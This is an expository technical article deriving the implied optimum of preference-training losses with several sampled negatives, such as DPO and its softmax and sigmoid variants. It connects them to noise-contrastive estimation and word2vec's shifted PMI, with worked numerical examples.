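# What preference training with many sampled negatives optimizes

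## Preference training and the losses that use several negatives

Preference training is a stage of building a language model in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between responses. A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a given prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. When the prompt is fixed, it can be written $\pi(y)$.

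A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected response tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

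In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using such pairs, developers first fit a reward model, which assigns each response a number, and then train the policy to produce responses with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Most losses with several negatives extend DPO.

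### From a reward objective to DPO

Let $r(y)$ be the reward of a response. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the policy before preference training. The KL term is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is there because the reward is only an estimate of what people want. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* that without the penalty, the policy can overfit the estimate or collapse onto a single high-reward response.

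This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this expression for $r$ into $J$, and the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

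The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Knowing the formula does not help much by itself, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Any policy $\pi$ is the best policy for *some* reward, namely $\beta \log (\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant. Call the part without the constant the score:

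$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. To connect it to data they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which response $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Only a difference of rewards enters, so the awkward $\beta \log Z$ drops out. Maximizing the likelihood of the observed comparisons then means minimizing

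$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(s(y_l) - s(y_w))$. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference model for the same scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a score of 1 means that the policy makes a response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. At $\beta = 1$, the same score means a factor of about 2.7.

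### Two losses with K negatives

A pair is a rather wasteful unit of data, since a model can produce many responses to one prompt. Suppose instead that each prompt comes with one preferred response $y^+$, the positive, and $K$ others $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the negatives. The softmax loss treats this as a multiple-choice question with $K+1$ options:

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s(y_k)}}\right].$$

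One way to derive it uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In that model, a judge picks the best item with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of the remaining items in the same way until all are ranked. If the data contain only the first pick, its probability is the fraction above with $r$ in place of $s$. Replacing $r$ by $s + \beta \log Z$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, so $Z$ cancels as it did for pairs.

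With $K = 1$ the loss is DPO. Divide the numerator and the denominator by $e^{s(y^+)}$:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + e^{s(y_1)}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(y^+) - s(y_1))}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y_1)\big).$$

The sigmoid loss asks a separate yes-or-no question about each response, whether it is a positive or a negative:

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(y^+)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(-s(y_k)\big)\right].$$

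This loss does not become DPO at $K = 1$, because it contains $\log \sigma(s(y^+)) + \log \sigma(-s(y_1))$, where DPO has the sigmoid of a difference. Both losses come from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique for fitting a distribution by telling its samples apart from noise.

The softmax loss depends only on the gaps between scores, whereas the sigmoid loss depends on their absolute levels. Adding 5 to every score changes the sigmoid loss but not the softmax loss. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) use this difference to explain why the probability of the preferred response often falls during DPO training. Nothing in the DPO loss prevents this so long as the probability of the rejected response falls faster. They found that a sigmoid-type loss kept the preferred response's probability from falling.

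The two losses also push differently on individual responses. Suppose there are $K = 4$ negatives and training has just started, so the policy equals the reference model and all scores are zero. Under the softmax loss, each of the five responses has probability 1/5 of being picked, so the gradient pushes the positive's score up with strength 4/5 and each negative's score down with strength 1/5. These pushes sum to zero throughout training. Under the sigmoid loss, the positive is pushed up and each negative is pushed down with strength 1/2, for a net downward push of 3/2. As training changes the scores, the softmax loss divides the downward push among the negatives in proportion to $e^{s}$, so a negative with a high score receives most of it. Under the sigmoid loss, the push on each negative depends only on its own score.

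Conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing formulas. Chen, Liu and colleagues write $M$ for the number of negatives. Chen, He and colleagues write $K$ for the total number of responses to a prompt. Their sigmoid-type loss averages the negative term, where the formula above sums it, and includes the positive in that average.

### Methods that use several negatives

Most of the published methods are the softmax loss, or something close to it, with a particular choice of data.

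- S-DPO, from Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, is the plain softmax loss. The prompt lists what a user has already watched or read, the positive is the title the user chose next, and the negatives are randomly sampled titles.
- MPO, from Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, sets a group of accepted responses against a group of rejected ones by putting a sum of $e^{s}$ over the accepted group in the numerator. It reduces to the softmax loss with one accepted response, and to DPO if the rejected group also has only one member.
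- MC-PO, from Chen, Liu and colleagues, takes a pool of candidates and draws the negative with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, so that training concentrates on mistakes the current policy is likely to make.
- InfoNCA and NCA, the two methods of Chen, He and colleagues, are versions of the softmax and the sigmoid loss for responses with numerical ratings. The ratings become soft labels, so a good runner-up still earns some credit.
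- *STAIF* (2026) applies the softmax loss, with one positive and several negatives, to prompts that contain complex instructions.
- *Mult-DPO* (2026) handles sets of liked and disliked items in recommendation. The order within each set is unknown, so the paper first extends DPO by adding up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the orders that fit, and then builds its own multinomial method on that foundation.
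- PRO and LiPO train on a ranking of several responses, with the policy itself in the role of the Plackett-Luce ranker, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes them.
- *DynamicPO* (2026) selects the negatives that lie near the boundary between preferred and rejected items, as a remedy for recommenders whose accuracy drops when the negatives become too many.

### The implied target

Each of these losses has an implied target, which is the policy that minimizes the expected loss given how the data are generated. If the negatives depend on the policy, the target is instead the policy that further training leaves unchanged. For DPO, the standard target is $\pi^*$, the solution of the reward objective. This is correct when the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$ and cover the responses well enough, but DPO can be run without checking either condition. For example, a developer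 can label a large model's outputs "preferred" and a small model's outputs "rejected" without comparing them, and DPO will still train on those labels.

What the loss does fit is easiest to see for a single pair of responses, $a$ and $b$. Let $P$ be the share of cases in which the data put $a$ over $b$, and let $d = s(a) - s(b)$. The expected loss on that pair is $-P \log \sigma(d) - (1-P) \log \sigma(-d)$. Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - P$, so the minimum lies at $\sigma(d) = P$, which means that $d$ equals the log-odds $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$. Writing $d$ out in terms of the policy gives

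$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, state DPO's optimum in this form, which contains no reward. The odds come from the dataset, so whoever assembles it determines them. A single policy can match the odds for every pair only if the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$ equal the odds of $a$ over $c$. When they do not, as with judges who prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, the policy that minimizes the loss is a compromise that also depends on how often each pair appears.

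Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analyze the case where the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions. DPO then behaves as if the reward were the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred distribution to the rejected one. They conclude that DPO and RLHF can produce very different policies. That seems right, and the difference matters because a response can have a high ratio merely by being rare among the rejected responses.

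In an example from *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preferred responses come from the reference model itself, so imitating them would leave the model unchanged. DPO still changes the model, and the policy it reaches depends on the distribution of the rejected responses. The paper derives which distribution of rejected responses leads to a chosen policy. In a synthetic test with a small set of possible outputs, DPO converged to the policy chosen in advance.

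*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar result at full scale. Plain supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, made the Olmo 3 model worse on every task in the evaluation. Pairing the same responses with rejected ones from a weaker model and training with DPO produced large gains. DPO was evidently not training the model to copy the preferred responses.

Kim and colleagues note that training often fails to reach the optimum because models have limited capacity and optimization is imperfect. Two losses with the same implied target can therefore produce different policies.

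### Two kinds of preference data

These methods use two kinds of dataset that have the same format, with a prompt, a winner and one or more losers in each row.

In the first kind of data, the positives come from a fixed source with distribution $p$, and the negatives are independent samples from a different source, $q$. In S-DPO, the positives are the user's actual choices. In SPIN, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), the positives are human-written answers and the negatives come from the model's previous iteration. (According to *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), the official SPIN code draws negatives evenly from the two previous iterations, so $q$ is a mixture.) Nobody judges individual responses in this kind of data, so in SPIN a human-written answer is the winner even when the model's answer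 is better.

In the second kind, all the candidates come from one sampler and a judge picks the winner. The standard procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization* is to sample both responses from the reference model and have people choose between them. Gupta and colleagues sample several responses from the policy and score them with a reward model; in the weighted version of MPO, those above the average score for their prompt become the accepted group. The winners are the samples the judge picked, so there is no separate positive distribution. Winner and loser are also not independent, since each got its label by comparison with the other.

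The same loss implies different targets for the two kinds of data. Suppose the sampler produces a certain response very often. In the first kind of data, that response is often used as a negative, which lowers its score however good it is. In the second kind, it appears in more comparisons, both as the winner and as the loser. With two candidates per prompt, its chance of beating a given rival depends only on the judge.

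Some pipelines mix the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO stage of Olmo 3 as including 125,000 pairs with the preferred response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement with users than training on the strong-versus-weak pairs alone. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of data, because the judge's biases also affect the labels.

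A prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, is enough to compare the targets by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model gives them the probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and that the positives come from $p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. A is the most likely response under the reference model, C is the most likely among the positives, and B is equally likely under both. A model that only imitated the positives would end at $p$. The distribution that a preference loss leads to depends on the loss, the sampler $q$, the number of negatives $K$ and $\beta$. For data of the second kind, a judge with preferences among A, B and C replaces $p$.

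## How classifying against noise learns a density ratio, and where log K comes from

When the positives come from one distribution, $p$, and the negatives from another, $q$, as in SPIN, both the softmax and the sigmoid loss amount to training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The optimal scores have simple formulas. To derive them, we first assume that training can set each response's score to any number, although a real policy has less freedom because its probabilities must sum to 1.

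### Noise-contrastive estimation

Statisticians often work with models that give only relative probabilities. Such a model might make one image twice as likely as another, but the constant that would scale these numbers into true probabilities takes too much computation to find. Ordinary maximum likelihood can't fit the constant as another parameter, because increasing it would raise the likelihood of the data without limit.

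Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, got around the problem by adding artificial data. Their method mixes the real observations with samples from a known noise distribution and trains a classifier to tell which is which. Suppose there are $K$ noise samples for every real one. An item $y$ then turns up as real data in proportion to $p(y)$ and as noise in proportion to $K q(y)$, so the best possible estimate of the probability that it is real is

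$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y) + K q(y)}.$$

A classifier that outputs this number has learned the density ratio $p(y)/q(y)$, because $K$ is known and the ratio is the only other quantity in the formula. If $q$ is also known, multiplying the ratio by $q(y)$ gives $p(y)$.

Their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), proves that with unlimited data the method has a single optimum, at the true log density. The fitted probabilities sum to 1 at that optimum, even though the method doesn't force them to. The proof requires the noise to have a nonzero probability of producing anything the data can contain. If the noise can never produce an item, the classifier can label that item "real" with complete confidence, and the label doesn't show how likely the item is.

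### The optimum of the sigmoid loss

The sigmoid loss is this classifier with the score $s$ inside the sigmoid. For a given prompt, a response $y$ is the positive with probability $p(y)$ and appears among the $K$ negatives $K q(y)$ times on average. Leaving out the argument $y$, its contribution to the expected loss is

$$\ell(s) = -p \log \sigma(s) - K q \log \sigma(-s).$$

The derivative of $\log \sigma(s)$ is $1 - \sigma(s)$, and that of $\log \sigma(-s)$ is $-\sigma(s)$. So

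$$\ell'(s) = -p\,(1 - \sigma(s)) + K q\, \sigma(s) = (p + Kq)\,\sigma(s) - p.$$

This is zero when $\sigma(s) = p/(p + Kq)$. The odds $\sigma(s)/(1-\sigma(s))$ equal $e^s$, and here they come to $p/(Kq)$, which gives

$$s = \log \frac{p}{q} - \log K.$$

The second derivative, $(p+Kq)\,\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$, is always positive, so there is no other minimum.

With the reference model as the sampler, the three responses A, B and C from before have $p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, so their density ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With $K = 4$, the best scores are $-2.30$ for A, $-1.39$ for B and $-0.47$ for C. Even C gets a negative score, although it is 2.5 times as likely among the positives as under the sampler, because with four negatives for each positive it still appears more often as a negative (0.8 times per prompt) than as the positive (0.5 times). Changing $K$ shifts all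 three scores by the same amount and does not change the gaps between them.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen's classifier outputs $1/(1 + K e^{-G})$, where $G$ is the modelled log ratio. This equals $\sigma(G - \log K)$, so the correction is built into the classifier and $G$ has no leftover $\log K$. The plain sigmoid loss omits the correction, so its scores have to include the $-\log K$ term.

### Word2vec and pointwise mutual information

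The best-known case of the uncorrected loss is word2vec, a program that learns to represent words as vectors (lists of numbers) from which words occur near each other. Each word has two vectors, one for its role as the main word $w$ and one for its role as a context word $c$ near some other word. The score of a pair $(w, c)$ is the dot product of $w$'s main vector and $c$'s context vector. A positive is a context word that occurs within a few words of $w$ in the text, and the $K$ negatives are words picked at random. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) presents this negative sampling as a simplification of noise-contrastive estimation. The original method needs the probability of each noise sample, while negative sampling needs only the samples. The simplification seemed harmless because the aim was to learn good vectors, and the scores would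 not be used as probabilities.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the dot products are aiming at. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times the pair occurs in the text, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the number of pairs that contain $w$ and $c$, and $|D|$ the number of all pairs. If the negatives follow the overall frequency of contexts, $\#(c)/|D|$, the pair appears as a positive $\#(w,c)$ times and as a negative about $K\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times. Writing $x$ for the dot product, everything in the objective that depends on $x$ is

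$$\#(w,c) \log \sigma(x) + K\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|} \log \sigma(-x),$$

which word2vec maximizes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log K = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log K.$$

PMI is pointwise mutual information, $\log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}$. It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent. Linguists were using it to measure association long before word2vec. The result is the sigmoid optimum with the word as the prompt and the context as the response. The positive distribution is $P(c \mid w)$, the sampler is $P(c)$, and their ratio is the fraction inside the PMI's logarithm.

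In a made-up text with a million pairs, "coffee" occurs in 2,000, "cup" in 5,000, and both in 100. If the two words occurred independently, they would appear together in 2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 pairs. The density ratio is therefore 100 / 10 = 10, and the PMI is $\log 10 = 2.30$.

| K | Times as a positive | Expected times as a negative | Best score | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
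|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 100 | 150 | −0.41 | 0.40 |

At $K = 15$ the score is negative, though "coffee" and "cup" are as strongly associated as before. A score is informative only when compared with other scores at the same $K$.

Levy and Goldberg also give an optimum for noise-contrastive estimation applied to words, which is the log conditional probability minus $\log K$. This differs from Gutmann and Hyvärinen's result only because the classifier corrects for the noise probability but not for $K$. Correcting for both removes the shift.

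### What the noise exponent does

Word2vec doesn't actually draw its negatives in proportion to word frequency. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* recommends raising the frequencies to the power 3/4 and rescaling, which did better than both the raw frequencies and a uniform distribution. The optimum is still $\log(p/q) - \log K$, with the new $q$ in it. Since $q(c)$ is now proportional to $\#(c)^{3/4}$,

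$$\log \frac{P(c \mid w)}{q(c)} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) + \tfrac{1}{4} \log \#(c) + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for all pairs. A context that is 10,000 times as common as another gains $\frac{1}{4}\log 10{,}000 = 2.30$ on it, as much as a tenfold increase in the density ratio would bring.

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, explain that the exponent might help because PMI overrates rare contexts. A word that occurs only a few times in the text gets a high PMI with any word it happens to stand next to, because its low frequency is in the denominator. The exponent makes rare words more frequent as negatives, which lowers their scores. When Levy and colleagues applied the same smoothing to older methods that compute PMI directly from counts, performance rose by more than 3 points per task on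 average.

Unlike $\log K$, the exponent can change which of two contexts scores higher, even though it affects only the sampler and not the co-occurrence data.

### The shift is a weight, not a count

Levy and colleagues point out that $K$ does two jobs. More negatives give a better estimate of the distribution they come from, and they also make the label "negative" more common. The shift comes entirely from the second of these, which is easy to check by giving each negative a weight $\lambda$ in the loss:

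$$\ell(s) = -p \log \sigma(s) - \lambda K q \log \sigma(-s).$$

The algebra is the same as before with $\lambda K$ in the place of $K$, so the optimum is

$$s = \log \frac{p}{q} - \log(\lambda K).$$

The product $\lambda K$ is the total weight on the negatives when the positive has weight 1. If the loss sums over the negatives, $\lambda$ is 1 and the shift is $\log K$. If it averages over them, $\lambda$ is $1/K$ and there is no shift. With averaging, the best score for "coffee" and "cup" is 2.30 whether there are 1, 5 or 15 negatives.

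*The Importance of Norm Regularization in Linear Graph Embedding* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a loss that already separates the negatives' total weight from their number. The paper studies vectors for the nodes of a network, where the positives are pairs of linked nodes. The total weight on a node's negatives is a constant $\kappa$ times the number of its neighbours, however many negatives there are. The paper gives the optimum when every node in the network serves as a negative, and the shift is still just $\log \kappa$.

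The choice between a sum and an average therefore matters in preference training. NCA averages its negative term, so adding responses does not build up a $\log K$ as it would in the summed loss.

### The optimum of the softmax loss

With the softmax loss the derivation goes through Bayes' rule. Put the positive and the $K$ negatives in random order and call them $y_0, \dots, y_K$. If the positive is in position $k$, the probability of seeing exactly these responses in this order is $p(y_k)$ times the product of $q(y_j)$ over all the other positions. Every position is equally likely beforehand. Dividing by the sum over all positions, and then dividing top and bottom by the product of all the $q(y_j)$, gives the probability that the positive is in position $k$:

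$$P(k \mid y_0, \dots, y_K) = \frac{p(y_k)/q(y_k)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} p(y_j)/q(y_j)}.$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between the true position and the model's prediction, $e^{s(y_k)}/\sum_j e^{s(y_j)}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. That happens for every possible set of responses at once if

$$s(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + c,$$

where $c$ is any constant for the prompt, since a factor of $e^c$ cancels.

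No other scores give the correct probabilities. Consider a set that contains some response $y$ once and another response $y'$ $K$ times. The predicted probability for the position of $y$ is $1/(1 + K e^{s(y') - s(y)})$, which is correct for only one value of $s(y') - s(y)$. This holds for any two responses, so it determines all the score differences. It also holds for any $K \geq 1$, and the differences do not depend on $K$. This argument is from Ma and Collins (2018), *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*.

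In the example with A, B and C, the pair with a single negative might be C and A. C is then the positive with probability 2.5/(2.5 + 0.4), or 0.86, and A with probability 0.14. With two negatives, the set might be A, B and C, with probabilities 0.10, 0.26 and 0.64. The odds of C over A are 6.25 in both cases. With one negative, the formula reproduces the result of Pan, Cai and colleagues for DPO.

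The softmax loss over sampled negatives has a different optimum from a softmax over all possible responses. Yang and Liu (2015), in *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization*, work out the full softmax for network nodes and find the log of the conditional probability plus an arbitrary constant for each node, $\log p + c$, with no division by $q$. The full softmax includes every alternative exactly once, whereas the sampled loss includes common ones more often, which lowers their scores at the optimum. The two optima agree only if the sampler is uniform or if $\log q$ is subtracted from the score inside the loss, as Ma and Collins do to recover $p$.

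### Why the sigmoid loss needs a stronger assumption

So far each prompt has had its own free scores. A real model shares its parameters across prompts. Ma and Collins asked when the two losses still recover the right conditional distribution as the data grow, a property called consistency. They write the model as $e^{s(x,y)}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum that normalizes the scores for prompt $x$. Here $s$ is the score before they subtract $\log q$.

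They prove that the softmax loss is consistent for every $K \geq 1$, provided that some setting of the parameters gives the right distribution after normalization. The sigmoid loss is also consistent for every $K \geq 1$, but only if, at that setting, $Z(x)$ is the same for all prompts. (Both losses approach the accuracy of maximum likelihood as $K$ grows.)

This is because only the sigmoid loss depends on the level of the scores. A model that gets all the comparisons within each prompt right can still have the wrong level on some prompts, and minimizing the sigmoid loss will then trade errors in level against errors in those comparisons. Giving each prompt its own adjustable constant would fix this, but in language modelling the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length.

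Their counterexample has two equally common prompts, each with two possible responses, and uniform noise. The model has two parameters. The first, $\theta_1$, is the unnormalized probability of the first response to the first prompt, and $\theta_2$ is the unnormalized probability of each of the other three combinations. The true values are 1 and 3, so the first prompt has probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, with $Z = 4$, and the second has 1/2 and 1/2, with $Z = 6$. The sigmoid loss, with one overall constant for both prompts, fits $\theta_1$ to 1/4. But it has to fit $\theta_2$ to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2 at once, which gives their average, 7/12. For the first prompt, the fitted odds of the first response over the second are therefore 3/7 instead of 1/3, and more data won't correct the error. The softmax loss recovers the correct odds, because $\theta_1/\theta_2 = 1/3$ fits both prompts.

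How much this matters in practice depends on the model. In simulations, Ma and Collins found that a simple model with no separate constant for each input stayed far from the true distribution when trained with the sigmoid loss, and the error grew with the number of inputs. They also trained recurrent neural networks of three sizes to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. There, with 1,600 negatives, the sigmoid loss gave better results than the softmax loss. Its perplexities (lower is better) were 104.8, 81.5 and 75.9 for the small, medium and large networks, against 110.6, 81.7 and 77.5 for the softmax loss.

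Their explanation is that the networks were flexible enough to keep $Z(x)$ roughly constant by themselves. Adding a penalty that pushes $Z(x)$ towards 1 improved the softmax loss to 105.4, 79.8 and 75.0, which beat the sigmoid loss with the same penalty on the medium and large networks. Fixing the level seems to help when a model can satisfy that constraint, but to introduce error otherwise.

### The objection about dimension

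The word2vec result is usually criticized for assuming vectors with unlimited dimensions. The derivation sets each dot product separately, as if changing the score of "coffee" and "cup" had no effect on the score of "coffee" and "mug". Levy and Goldberg's experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion pairs. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions for all words and contexts contain only about 379 million numbers, so they cannot fit all the pairs exactly.

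Levy and Goldberg acknowledged this and measured how far the trained vectors fell short of the best possible value of the objective. With $K = 5$, the gap was 39.3% at 100 dimensions, 36.0% at 500 and 7.1% at 1,000. With $K = 15$, it was between 6% and 8% at all three sizes.

What the vectors do when they cannot reach the optimum follows from the loss itself. Write $n = p + Kq$ for how often a pair appears under either label and $t = p/n$ for the share of positives. The loss on the pair exceeds its minimum by

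$$n \left[\, t \log \frac{t}{\sigma(s)} + (1-t) \log \frac{1-t}{1-\sigma(s)} \,\right].$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between the correct label probabilities and the predicted ones. Vectors of limited dimension therefore minimize a sum of these divergences that weights frequent pairs more heavily than rare ones. *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling* (2016) similarly states that the best vectors of a given dimension are the best approximation to the shifted PMI table by a KL criterion.

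Later papers mostly confirm the formula but criticize the substitute algorithm Levy and Goldberg based on it. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) objects that short vectors directly violate the assumption of independent dot products, but its own derivation doesn't use that assumption and still finds that each dot product should approximate PMI minus $\log K$. Levy and Goldberg's algorithm replaced the negative entries of the table with zero and compressed the result with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that minimizes squared error. *Riemannian Optimization for Skip-Gram Negative Sampling* (2017) notes that this changes both the table and the measure of error, and *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019) adds that the algorithm did not reproduce word2vec's results. Levy and Goldberg themselves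 reported that it missed the optimum by about 266% at $K = 15$.

Compression also keeps some of the interesting structure. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) studied why word vectors support analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. The structure behind these analogies appears even in the few strongest components of the table of density ratios. It becomes clearer with more components up to a point, after which adding more makes little difference. It is also clearer in the logarithms of the ratios than in the ratios themselves.

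Another problem is that many pairs never occur in the text. Their PMI is $\log 0$, or minus infinity, which no finite vectors can produce. Salle and Villavicencio (2019), in *Why So Down?*, drew 100,000 pairs the way word2vec-style training does and found that 41.7% of them never occurred together. Levy and colleagues argue that this is harmless in word2vec, because the sigmoid is so flat at very negative scores that a score of −5 gives almost the same loss as minus infinity. But if the missing entries are replaced with zero, each such pair adds $\log 2$ to the loss every time it is drawn as a negative. Levy and Goldberg report that a table clipped in this way is almost perfectly optimal, which is hard to reconcile with that added loss. *Towards a Better Understanding of Predict and Count Models* (2015) also questions this, pointing out that clipping discards exactly the unobserved pairs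 that negative sampling is meant to use.

Preference data are much sparser than word counts. Most responses longer than a few words occur only once in a dataset, as a positive or as a negative. If the model could score each response independently, it would fit the dataset best by scoring every positive at plus infinity and every negative at minus infinity. The density ratio instead minimizes the expected loss. A model trained on finite data can only get near it by giving similar responses similar scores and not fitting the labels too closely.

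Gao and colleagues show the same thing in experiments on networks, where a node typically has fewer neighbours than its vector has dimensions. They prove that such vectors can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, so limiting the dimension cannot explain why they work on new data. In their experiments, the vectors generalized well as long as their norms stayed small, which was mostly a result of stopping training early. With little or no penalty on the norms, performance on unseen links began to fall after 5 to 20 passes through the data, while the norms kept growing.

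## The target when negatives come from a fixed sampler

The softmax loss is lowest when every response's score equals the log of its density ratio plus a constant $c$. Since the score is $\beta \log (\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the best scores translate directly into a best policy. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + c.$$

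Now divide by $\beta$ and exponentiate. The probabilities have to sum to 1, which leaves only one possible value for the constant, $c = -\beta \log Z$, and the policy is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the implied target of the softmax loss with a fixed sampler, including DPO, which is the case $K = 1$. It does not depend on the number of negatives. We can fix $c$ this way only because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax loss unchanged.

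The derivation assumes that training can reach any policy, that $p$ and $q$ can produce the same responses, and that the positive and the negatives are drawn independently. It is easy to violate independence by accident, for instance by making each negative out of its positive. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried an extreme version of this, making each rejected response by swapping two tokens in the preferred one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on these pairs won 1.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to open-ended instructions. When they instead picked the rejected response at random from a set of candidates that included the damaged copy, the model won 23.6%. Pairs that only compare each answer with its own damaged copy contain no information about whether one good answer should be more likely than another, so the density ratio does not describe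 what DPO learns from them.

### Published versions of the formula

Pan and colleagues prove the formula for DPO by showing that the derivative of the loss with respect to the policy is zero there. They also show that the same policy minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

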